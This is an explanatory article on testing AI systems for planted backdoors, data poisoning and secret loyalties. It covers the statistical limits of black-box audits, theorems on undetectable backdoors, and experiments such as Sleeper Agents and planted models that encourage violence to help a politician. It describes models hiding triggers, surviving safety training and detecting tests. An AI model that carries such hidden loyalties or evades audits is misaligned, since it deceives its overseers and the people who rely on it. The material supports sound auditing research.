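# Testing and auditing AI systems for hidden corruption and flawed principles without agreed testing guidelines

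## What hidden corruption, flawed principles and an audit are

A language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. An AI system is a product that a company builds around one or more such models, such as a chatbot or an assistant that advises a hospital on what equipment to buy. These systems make mistakes, as other software does, but they can also have two faults that are harder to notice because the system may appear to work well. Someone may have deliberately corrupted the model so that it secretly serves an outside interest or misbehaves when it receives a hidden signal. Or the model may work as its developer designed it, but on bad principles. An audit, in the broadest sense, is a systematic check of a system or its developer against some standard.

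### How developers build a model, and where corruption can enter

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment with guidance from over 100 experts, describes AI development as a series of stages that often overlap. Developers first collect and clean training data, much of it from the internet. In pretraining, they run billions or trillions of examples through the model, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights each time it makes errors. Weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between the model's units. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge.

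Post-training then shapes the base model for use. Developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. At this stage the model learns many of the values in the developer's written principles, the document that describes how the model should behave and what it should value. Developers next combine the model with filters, tools and a user interface. They or their business customers usually add a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's input. Developers then deploy the finished system for real use and continue to update it.

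A model's behaviour comes from training, so an inspector cannot find a planted fault by reading the program line by line. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report addressed to the US government, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) trace where such a fault could enter. Outsiders can plant text in the pretraining data because developers gather much of it from public sources. They have little control over the result, since the developer's filters may remove the text or it may not have the intended effect. However, they may need only a small amount of text. Banerjee and Aarne cite experiments in which 250 malicious documents were enough to corrupt models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights.

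Post-training data is mostly private, so corrupting it generally takes an insider, though outsiders can influence some sources, such as user ratings. An insider can study the filters beforehand, and Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet this data less strictly than they vet text from the internet. They also worry that an attacker could train a corrupted model elsewhere and swap it for the genuine one. To defend against this, they propose a checksum, a short fingerprint that anyone can recompute from the file of weights, with a signature at each stage of development. Corruption can also enter through the system prompt. An instruction there to favour one supplier would corrupt the hospital's assistant without changing the underlying model, so a test of the model alone would miss it.

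Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely attackers, and company insiders and terrorist groups moderately likely. They think ordinary criminals have little reason to try, because theft and ransomware pay better. They single out executives among the insiders because they can often override security controls and influence internal reviews.

### From a fixed signal to a general loyalty

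A backdoor is behaviour built into a model that appears only in response to a particular signal, called a trigger, which can be a word, a date, a topic or a situation. A backdoor is one possible result of data poisoning, which means corrupting a model by slipping chosen examples into its training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a glossary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, adds that an effective trigger must be rare in normal operation. A common one would disrupt the system's ordinary work and make users suspicious. Because the trigger is rare, most tests don't include it.

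A secret loyalty is an undisclosed tendency of a model to advance the interests of a particular person or organisation. That person or organisation is the beneficiary, which most papers call the "principal". Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes two dimensions along which such loyalties vary: how wide a range of situations activates them, and how much freedom the model has in choosing what to do. Together these give a rough scale, which the hospital's purchasing assistant can illustrate:

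- At the narrow end, a certain catalogue number in the request makes the assistant recommend one particular infusion pump. Signal and response are both fixed.
- Further along, the assistant argues for a certain manufacturer whenever a purchase is large and the buyer seems undecided. The condition is broader, and the arguments vary with the case.
- At the general end there is no set condition. In any task, from drafting a tender to summarising a safety notice, the assistant's output leans towards the manufacturer wherever an opening exists.

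Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, give the middle of this scale an exact definition. Let A be the beneficiary and c the private condition that activates the loyalty. A model has a narrow secret loyalty if, when c is present, it is measurably more likely than a clean baseline model to produce outputs that favour A:

P(output favours A | c, corrupted model) > P(output favours A | c, baseline model)

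When c is absent, the corrupted model shows no such shift. Lamerton and Roger also require that someone installed the loyalty before deployment, that the model conceals it, and that it does harm when active. They made their own planted models, which have a known hidden fault and are used to test detection methods. Because they still had the originals, they could measure the difference. A hospital that buys a finished system normally has no clean version to compare it with.

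A model could have both a backdoor and a secret loyalty, for example if a password activates a loyalty that is otherwise dormant. According to *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, an auditor must then search for the trigger, as with an ordinary backdoor, but the activated model pursues its beneficiary's goals flexibly. Researchers also define the terms differently. Banerjee and Aarne reserve "sophisticated secret loyalty" for a model that schemes on an attacker's behalf without needing a trigger, and they judged that the models of the time were not capable of this. Lamerton and Roger's models would not qualify under that definition. Whether someone claims that secret loyalties already exist or that they remain a future danger therefore depends partly on the definition they use.

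A hidden objective is a goal that a model pursues and does not disclose when asked, whether or not anyone intended it. A secret loyalty is a hidden objective that someone deliberately instilled to serve a particular beneficiary. Other hidden objectives could arise by accident, when the objective that developers specify in training poorly matches what they want. If a developer rewards the purchasing assistant each time a committee approves its recommendation, the model may learn to seek approval and say little about a product's drawbacks. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) points out that a secret loyalty targets a specific beneficiary, so an auditor can at least list candidates and test them. This may make secret loyalties easier to audit than accidental objectives, though Lamerton and Roger found that detection stayed low even for auditors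 who knew the beneficiary.

### Telling corruption from flawed principles

Whether a bad recommendation comes from corruption or from flawed principles depends on the developer as well as the model. It matters whether the developer intended the behaviour and whether anyone disclosed it to the people who rely on the system. The table gives one invented example for each combination, all about the hospital's assistant.

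| | Disclosed | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer intended it** | The published principles tell the assistant to rank equipment by purchase price alone. It recommends cheap ventilators that break down often. | The developer owns shares in a ventilator manufacturer and trains the assistant to favour that firm, without telling the hospital. |
| **Developer did not intend it** | After release the developer discovers that the assistant overrates well-known brands, and warns its customers while it works on a correction. | An outsider has poisoned the training data. A certain phrase in a request makes the assistant recommend one supplier, and the developer does not know. |

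Hidden corruption belongs in the right-hand column. The clearest case of flawed principles is at the top left, where the hospital can read the price rule and object to it. Kwon and colleagues think that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with loyalties that a developer documents openly. Secret loyalties, they argue, are meant to escape all three and require technical detection. Disclosure does not make the price rule a good one, and it helps only if somebody reads the document and has the standing to complain. A developer that never publishes its principles can also end up in the right-hand column without any sabotage.

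The row labels can be hard to apply because a developer is an organisation whose members may want different things. If one executive has a loyalty installed without colleagues' knowledge, it is debatable whether "the developer" intended it. Banerjee and Aarne write that human organisations already blur the line between editorial standards and enforced loyalty, citing the editorial policies of news networks and the content rules of social media platforms.

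Asking whether a system is "aligned" doesn't settle the matter either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, and notes that these may belong to developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. The assistant with the price rule is well aligned with its developer but badly aligned with the patients. Testers can establish by observation that it follows the rule, but to call the rule bad they also need a standard for judging it, and people disagree about such standards. For example, Banerjee and Aarne point out that different groups hold incompatible views of what would count as politically neutral.

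### What an audit is, and what it is not

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. Its purpose is to give assurance that the organisation's statements are accurate, that it meets the applicable standards, or both. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) quotes a slightly wider definition from a recent book that also allows an audit to test a system against "expectations". An auditor could then proceed where no formal standard exists.

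Brundage and colleagues divide the work into verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation, which measures or describes a system's properties. An auditor of the purchasing assistant might verify the developer's statement that no supplier paid for favourable treatment, and might evaluate how often the assistant recommends each supplier for the same need. Verification achieves little, they note, if the claims are trivial, as when a company says only that it thought about safety before deploying its system. They therefore want auditors to apply outside standards too, including informal best practice, but AI auditing has few established standards. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, found no widely adopted norms for conducting AI audits as of January 2024. Two years later, Brundage and colleagues still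 described standards for how companies should work with outside assessors as nascent.

People often use "audit" loosely for other kinds of checks. A benchmark is a standardised test on a fixed set of tasks, usually with a numerical score. A benchmark of five hundred purchasing cases with known best answers would measure how good the assistant's advice normally is, but if none of the cases contains the trigger, a model with a backdoor can score as well as a clean one. In a red-team exercise, testers search for flaws, often using an attacker's methods, and may find problems no one had foreseen. They don't have to judge whether the system meets a standard. An auditor can use the results of both benchmarks and red-team exercises.

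A certificate is a formal statement that a system or organisation meets a standard, and an audit can provide the basis for one. Because developers keep changing their systems, Brundage and colleagues propose that a certificate should stay valid only while the assumptions behind it remain true. A material change would automatically downgrade the certificate or send it back for review.

### Access, independence and error

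With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit because it works whatever the system's internal design and yields concrete evidence about how the actual system behaves. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the model's weights and internal activity, and usually fine-tune the model to see whether dormant behaviour emerges. Grey-box access falls between the two and reveals some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words.

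Access to training records is separate, and Casper and colleagues call it "outside-the-box" access. It covers the training data, the code, the documentation and the findings of the developer's own tests. Sources differ on whether white-box access includes training data. The glossary of Brundage and colleagues includes it, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that white-box access typically leaves it out. An auditor looking for corruption has reason to ask which is meant. The weights are what training produced, but the evidence of who added a dataset, or of whether the model in use is the one the developer trained, is in the records: logs of training runs, saved copies of the model from earlier stages, and lists of who had access.

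Casper and colleagues consider black-box access too weak for a rigorous audit. There are so many possible inputs that auditors have to guess which ones matter, and black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Companies have argued otherwise. Google, lobbying the European Union in 2021 on a draft of its AI law, said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated.

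In a self-assessment the developer checks its own system, while a third-party auditor is neither the developer nor the customer. Developers know their systems far better, but they also have a product to release, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. Outsiders have fewer such conflicts but often see too little of the system. Diakopoulos allows that an internal audit may have value if the unit doing it has real power and independence; a check by the product team itself would be better called an "evaluation". Hidden corruption is another reason for outside scrutiny, because the person who planted the fault may work for the developer and may even oversee the self-assessment. Some third-party audits justify more confidence than others, and Brundage and colleagues propose graded levels of assurance to express this.

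A test for corruption can err in two ways. A false negative is a clean result for a corrupted system. It can occur because the auditor never found the trigger, or because of test recognition, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested and possibly behave differently. A false alarm is a finding of corruption in a sound system. For example, the hospital's assistant may repeatedly recommend one manufacturer's ventilators because they are the best available. To guard against false alarms, auditors use a matched control, a comparison test that changes only the suspected factor. They might give the assistant the same product descriptions with the manufacturers' names swapped. If it still recommends the same manufacturer, the auditor has evidence of favouritism, although the test cannot show whether somebody planted it or the model picked it up from ordinary text about a famous brand.

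## What a clean test result can prove: the theory

### Finding nothing in 300 tests

Suppose an auditor sends 300 randomly chosen requests to the hospital's purchasing assistant and finds no fault in any of the answers. The assistant may be sound, or it may fail so seldom that 300 requests missed every failure. Let p be the probability that a single request produces a failure. If the requests are independent of one another, the chance of n clean answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. The auditor can then ask how large p could be before a clean run becomes surprising, taking "surprising" to mean a chance of 5%:

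(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 tests the limit is 1%, which statisticians call a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. A system that fails more often would pass all 300 tests less than one time in twenty. The probability that the failure rate is below 1% also depends on how likely failures were to begin with, so it need not be 95%.

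Medical researchers use the same "rule of three" when a drug trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper for people who combine such trials, recommends asking how thoroughly each trial looked for harm as well as how many patients it followed. Thoroughness also matters when testing the assistant, because if the person scoring its answers notices only half of the slanted recommendations, the bound doubles to 2%.

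In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated how often a faulty system would pass every test. In the table, 520 is the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and 2,100 is the size of the largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed.

| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
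| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Kaur disagrees with critics who consider safety benchmarks close to worthless. When the choice is between a failure rate of 1% and one of 0.5%, 520 clean answers shift the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. When it is between one failure in 1,000 prompts and one in 2,000, the same result shifts them by a factor of only 1.3. Flawed principles often affect enough answers for testing to detect them, whereas backdoors are designed to trigger rarely. An assistant that ranks equipment by purchase price alone, for example, will do so in most of its answers, and a few hundred requests will show the pattern.

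The rule also assumes that the tests are independent, but test sets often contain many variations on a few templates. If the auditor's 300 requests are 12 requests worded 25 ways each, and answers within a group are mildly correlated (a coefficient of 0.1), they provide about as much information as 88 independent requests. The bound rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%. Developers seldom publish enough detail for readers to make this correction. In the documentation for its Claude 2 model, Anthropic reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts, but it had sampled five responses to each prompt. As Kaur points out, a reader cannot work out how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers learn even less from a reported rate of 0% if the developer does not give the number of tests. According to *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026),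 they also need to know how the developer chose the tests and what it counted as a failure.

### A trigger that occurs once in a million conversations

Suppose someone has planted a backdoor in a widely used chatbot, and its trigger turns up in one conversation in a million. An auditor who runs 10,000 random tests has a chance of 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1%, of meeting the trigger at least once. If the chatbot handles 100 million conversations a day, the backdoor will fire about 100 times a day. That volume is plausible, since *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the traffic of deployed models at billions of queries a day.

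Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the general formula. If a share ε of the test inputs contains the trigger, and the auditor will accept a probability η of missing it, the number of random tests needed is at least

m = ln(1/η) / ε

If a trigger occurs once in a million inputs and the auditor accepts a 5% risk of missing it, m is about 3 million. Even if the test includes the trigger, the auditor may not notice its effect, because a single recommendation of a particular infusion pump may look unremarkable among 3 million answers.

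To estimate rare failures from fewer tests, Jones and colleagues measured how likely each query was to produce a bad output, even when the sampled output was harmless. They then extrapolated from the ten riskiest queries in a small test set to the riskiest query in a much larger one. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method needs warning signs in the small set. A backdoor with an exact trigger may give none, because every query without the trigger can have essentially the same risk as in a clean model.

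In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center, which studies the theory of AI alignment, tried to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to find by random sampling. One of their methods searches for inputs that lead to the rare output, then corrects the estimate for this deliberate search. Another fits a statistical distribution to the scores a model computes for possible next words and extrapolates into the tail. Both did better than random sampling, and the search method did best. However, the experiments used small models of one to four layers and an exactly specified input distribution. A follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), uses the model's internal activity to estimate probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, again for a single output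 word under a specified distribution.

### When the tests do not resemble real use

All these calculations assume that the auditor draws the tests at random from the conversations the system will actually have. Auditors more often write their own requests or take them from a benchmark. The 3/n bound then applies to requests of that kind and, without a further assumption, places no limit on the failure rate in use. Kaur shows this with an extreme case in which all failures lie in a region that contains almost none of the test inputs but almost all of the real ones.

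Something similar could easily happen at the hospital. If the auditor invents supplier names to keep the test neutral, and the trigger is the name of a real manufacturer, the test will miss the backdoor whether it is run 300 times or 3 million. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from real users, and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another over three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. But those users were mostly making ordinary requests, so the benchmarks may be closer to what attackers send. Kaur knew of no large public collection of attackers' queries that could be used to check this.

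Srivastava derived a lower bound on an auditor's worst-case error. Let ε again be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, δ the larger share in real use, and L the difference in average harm between inputs with and without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the auditor runs m tests and mε is no more than 1/6, any estimate of the risk in real use will, in the worst case, be wrong by at least (5/24)δL on average. If every input in real use contains the trigger (δ = 1) and the trigger raises harm from 0 to 1 (L = 1), that error is over 20 percentage points.

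Choosing each test based on earlier answers does not help if the trigger inputs are scattered at random, because each new test still has only a probability ε of hitting one. Srivastava notes that the trigger would then, on average, be just as rare in use as in testing. Someone can make it common in use but hard to find in tests only by knowing something the auditor does not, such as a password. Real triggers may also be less random than the theorem assumes. For example, an auditor who suspects that manufacturers' names are triggers can test those names.

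A developer could sample tests from its own records of real conversations, which would make the 3/n bound valid for those conversations. The bound still would not cover a trigger that has yet to occur. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on rare failures (Hilton, 2025), gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A related problem arises if a model can tell an audit from ordinary work, because the tests then differ from real use in a way that can affect its behavior.

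### What a flag or a pass is worth

Suppose next that the auditor has a method for detecting corruption and knows its error rates. It flags 80% of corrupted models and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If 1% of models are corrupted, an auditor who examines 10,000 of them can expect these results:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Corrupted** | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| **Sound** | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
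| **Total** | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

About 14% of the flagged models (80 of 575) are corrupted, compared with about 0.2% of the cleared models (20 of 9,425). A pass therefore cuts the probability of corruption about fivefold, from 1% to 0.2%. A flag raises it about fourteenfold, but a flagged model is still more likely to be sound than corrupted. A single flag should be taken seriously, but it is not enough reason to withdraw a product.

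The 1% is an assumption, and the results depend heavily on it. If only one model in 10,000 is corrupted, a flagged model has a 0.16% chance of being corrupted. The rate could instead be one in five, perhaps because the auditor examines only models from a developer already under suspicion. A flagged model would then have an 80% chance of being corrupted, and a model that passed would have a 5% chance. A second test helps if its errors are independent of those of the first. At the original 1%, two flags would raise the probability of corruption to about 72%. But if the assistant's honest preference for a well-made ventilator caused a false alarm on the first test, it may well cause one on the second.

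Kaur recommends measuring the detection rate on a positive control, which here would be a planted model. The auditor also needs the false-alarm rate from sound models, because a high detection rate means little by itself. If a method flags 90% of corrupted models and 10% of sound ones, a pass reduces the odds of corruption by a factor of nine. If it flags 90% of corrupted models but also 85% of sound ones, a pass reduces the odds by a factor of only 1.5. The measured detection rate will be too high if the suspect model recognises tests better than the planted one does.

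### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

So far the auditor's difficulty has been that triggers are rare. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether a dishonest trainer could hide a backdoor from any feasible test, however well chosen. They studied classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. In their example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly.

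They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the corrupted classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. They proved two main results:

- **With black-box access**, an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor whatever training procedure produced the classifier. Without the key, an auditor cannot efficiently find even one input on which the corrupted and original classifiers differ. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography rests on the same assumption.
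- **With white-box access**, the proof covers only certain networks with a single hidden layer, in which the weights of that layer are random numbers. The auditor may see the whole model and its training data and still cannot detect the backdoor. For one type of network the proof assumes that certain problems about high-dimensional lattices are hard, as some newer encryption does. For the other it assumes that no efficient algorithm can find a particular kind of faint pattern in random data (the "sparse PCA" problem).

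These assumptions are standard but unproven. The theorem shows that such backdoors can exist, but it is not evidence that any particular deployed system contains one. It also concerns a classifier whose answer the attacker can flip. A model with a secret loyalty might instead argue for its beneficiary in varied ways, and the theorem does not specifically address how well a model could hide that behaviour.

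Later work weakened one part of the result and extended others. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that in the lattice-based version, someone without the key can efficiently find manipulated inputs at least as effective as those the key provides, so the hidden backdoor gives its owner no real advantage.

They then proved a stronger theorem for a class of networks with many layers. The distributions of corrupted and honest models are so close that even an auditor with unlimited computing power and access to every weight could hardly tell them apart. The key lets its owner find pairs of very different inputs that the model treats as nearly the same. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can do this efficiently. Honest models have such pairs too, but only the dishonest trainer knows where they are, and an auditor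 can't detect that knowledge by inspecting the weights.

This theorem assumes that the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, that the later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and that the inputs are whole numbers within a limited range. Bogdanov and colleagues argue that each assumption has precedents in practice. The proof does not cover today's large language models, which learn their first layer along with the rest.

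### Does the theorem apply to models trained in the ordinary way?

Goldwasser and colleagues called the white-box result a proof of concept. The 2022 proof leaves the random layer unchanged, whereas developers usually start a network with random weights and then change them through long training. That training might remove a backdoor hidden in the starting weights. The researchers could not determine whether their white-box backdoors would survive it, but they proved that their black-box backdoors can be made to survive any amount of further training by the standard method.

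Each attempt to close the gap has a limitation. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to a class of language models. Its proof relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic method of scrambling a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Bogdanov and colleagues object that this method is far too slow for practical use and that in this setting even the honest models must contain scrambled programs. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves undetectability for commonly used kinds of image classifier, again assuming that the sparse PCA problem is hard. The proof compares the corrupted classifier with a copy of the original with random noise added, so it does not show that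 the corrupted classifier is indistinguishable from a freshly trained one.

Nobody yet has a mathematical description of the weights that ordinary training produces. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), which offers a full proof only for an idealised case, calls finding one an open problem. Without such a description, nobody can prove that a corrupted network is indistinguishable from ordinary ones, and it is equally hard to prove that a corrupted network must stand out.

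The white-box theorems concern an attacker who controls the training process or the finished weights. Outsiders who poison the training data have less control, and Goldwasser and colleagues thought they would probably leave traces that statistical methods can find. The theorems are therefore more worrying for the hospital if it distrusts the developer than if it distrusts the internet text that an honest developer used to train the model.

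### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An auditor who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to make it harmless. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Their example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer. An error planted at x + y does no damage because the user rarely asks that question directly.

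Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that similar methods can neutralise backdoors in some machine-learning models with only black-box access. The methods work when the correct answers have a simple mathematical structure, for example if they lie close to a linear formula or a polynomial, or depend on only a few of the inputs. A model that predicts a pump's running costs from its hours of use might qualify. Choosing a supplier from a written tender has no known structure like this, and there is no obvious way to split the request into random pieces and reassemble the answer. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real systems.

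The 2022 paper also analysed a simpler remedy, adding random noise to the input. The noise can mask a small trigger, but the defender has to know roughly how large the trigger is. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can choose a larger trigger.

### When defence is possible

An auditor could also check each input as it arrives instead of judging the whole model in advance. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker chooses a function, such as a rule for accepting invoices, and then receives a randomly drawn trigger. The attacker must alter the function so that it gives the wrong answer on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a share ε of all inputs. The defender then receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to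 say which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if ε is small compared with 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how rich a class of functions is by the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. In a simple class, a function that goes wrong on the trigger but stays almost unchanged elsewhere must be unusual. The defender can therefore learn a more typical function from samples and check whether the two disagree on the input in question.

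With realistic computing power, the defender can still win for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. For small decision trees, the defender only has to check whether the input leads unusually deep into the tree, which takes very little computation. Defence fails for the class of all reasonably sized logical circuits, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, because this class is rich enough for the attacker to scramble the function.

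Christiano and colleagues doubt that ordinary training would ever produce the scrambled circuits in their proof. They find it much more plausible that a trained network is hard to read in a looser sense, which could cause similar problems. Their positive results also have a weakness, because the attacker in their game cannot choose the trigger, and a saboteur who wants to favour one manufacturer will choose it. When they let the attacker choose, hiding the backdoor became too easy.

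### What theory leaves open to an auditor

Despite these results, auditors can still search for a particular kind of corruption. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, proved that no detector can work against every possible attacker, except when the set of possible inputs is very small. A useful detector therefore has to assume something about the attacker, and they note that such detectors have succeeded in specific cases. By the formula for rare triggers, an auditor who guesses well enough to include the trigger in one test out of 100, instead of one in a million, needs 300 tests instead of 3 million. A clean result then covers only the suspicion that the auditor tested, and Lamerton and Roger's low detection rates show that knowing who benefits from the corruption may not be enough to find it.

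White-box access can also help if the auditor has a probe, a tool that reads from the model's internal activity whether the trigger condition is active. The number of samples needed to estimate the risk then depends on the quality of the probe, not on how rarely the trigger appears in tests. Srivastava calculates that a probe half as good needs four times as many samples. This assumes that the auditor can build the probe, knows its error rates and has samples from real use. The white-box theorems show that for some networks, no amount of reading the weights will be enough.

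The training record may contain evidence that the finished model does not. A defender who had the secret key used to build one of the scrambled circuits of Christiano and colleagues could easily find its trigger. But the record would have to be unusually complete. In the networks of Bogdanov and colleagues, honest and dishonest training use the same data and procedure and differ only in where the random numbers come from. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore suggest that the customer supply the random numbers, that the trainer prove it drew them fairly, or that several parties generate them together so that one honest party is enough. They think this could work when a customer only rents computing power and specifies the whole procedure. It is considerably harder when the customer also relies on the trainer's expertise, as the hospital does.

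## Experiments that test a corrupted model by questioning it

Auditors who clear a released system rarely find out whether they were right, because nobody knows for certain which systems are corrupted. To measure how well a testing method works, researchers can plant a known fault in a model, confirm that the fault works, and count how often the method finds it. They can also run the method on the original model to count false alarms. Collections of models with planted faults, such as AuditBench, now let different teams try their methods on the same faults. The counts apply only to faults that researchers thought of planting, and a real saboteur might hide a fault better or worse than they did.

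### A backdoor that outlasted safety training

Hubinger and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known early experiment of this kind, *Sleeper Agents*. In one set-up, their models wrote safe computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers then applied the safety training methods that developers commonly used: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which finds prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to respond differently to them. The backdoors persisted after this training, most strongly in the largest models.

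Adversarial training stopped the bad behaviour on the prompts that the testers had found, but the models still misbehaved when the true trigger appeared, and they had become better at telling it from similar text. Such a model would look cured to a tester who did not know the trigger. Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors themselves, so the experiment does not show how common backdoors are in real systems, but it does mean that a developer cannot cite safety training as proof that a model has none.

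### Asking a model whom it serves

Lamerton and Roger built their planted models to test how much an auditor would need to know before questioning could expose a secret loyalty. They used three versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, a family of open models, with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion weights, and gave each a loyalty to the same unnamed politician. If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help the politician, the model encouraged violence or sabotage. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant.

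They first checked that the models had the loyalty. In new conversations that met the condition, all three models showed it about 70% of the time. When the user supported a different politician, the models showed it in at most one conversation in 100.

The auditors then questioned the models in five ways. They asked directly about the loyalty. They wrote the first words of the model's answer and let the model continue. They did the same with a supposedly private planning note. They had the model continue a text about its loyalty outside the chat format. Finally, they supplied one message and let the model write both sides of the conversation from there. Each technique used ten handwritten prompts, sampled three times each, giving 30 answers for every combination of model, technique and level of knowledge.

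| What the auditor knew | Best result for any one technique | All five techniques together (1.5B / 7B / 32B) |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| The same, plus the condition that activates this one | 0% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| The same, plus the beneficiary but not the condition | 17% | 4.7% / 3.3% / 6.0% |
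| Both the condition and the beneficiary | 33% | 4.7% / 13.3% / 16.7% |

Knowing only the condition did not help. Knowing the politician helped a little, and the best result was 17% (five of 30 answers), from asking the 7-billion-weight model directly. The marking scheme may partly explain the difference. A confession counted only if it included the politician, the condition and the behaviour, and an auditor who knew the politician could put the name in the question. According to Lamerton and Roger, direct questioning also failed under realistic conditions in an earlier blind audit by Marks and colleagues.

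By the formula for a clean run of tests, a result of 0 out of 30 is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9.5%. Lamerton and Roger's own interval, from a slightly different formula, runs from 0 to 11%. Both upper limits are a little too low, because the 30 answers came from only ten prompts. Pooling the five techniques gives 0 out of 150 for each model at each of the first three levels, which lowers the limit to about 2%. At that rate, an auditor who asked several hundred questions might have got a confession.

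But one confession among hundreds of denials would be hard to interpret, because language models readily invent hidden motives when pressed. Lamerton and Roger used another model to pick out the apparent confessions, then read each one themselves. About a third did not match the loyalty they had planted. They could discard those because they knew the right answer, which a real auditor would not know.

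### How an automated auditor works

Prepared questions are a crude way to audit a model because they do not adapt to its answers. Lamerton and Roger therefore also used Petri, a free tool in which one language model audits another. Anthropic released it in October 2025. An audit runs like this:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which is a short description in ordinary language of what to look for. For the hospital's purchasing assistant, it might ask whether the assistant pushes one manufacturer when a buyer seems undecided.
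2. A language model acting as the auditor turns this into a scenario. It invents a user, writes a system prompt and makes up tools, such as a search of the equipment catalogue.
3. The auditor model plays the user and talks to the model under test. If that model searches the catalogue, the auditor invents the search results.
4. If the conversation leads nowhere, for example because the model refuses a request, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try something else.
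5. A third model acts as judge. It reads the finished transcript and scores it for traits such as deception or flattery.
6. The researcher reads the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

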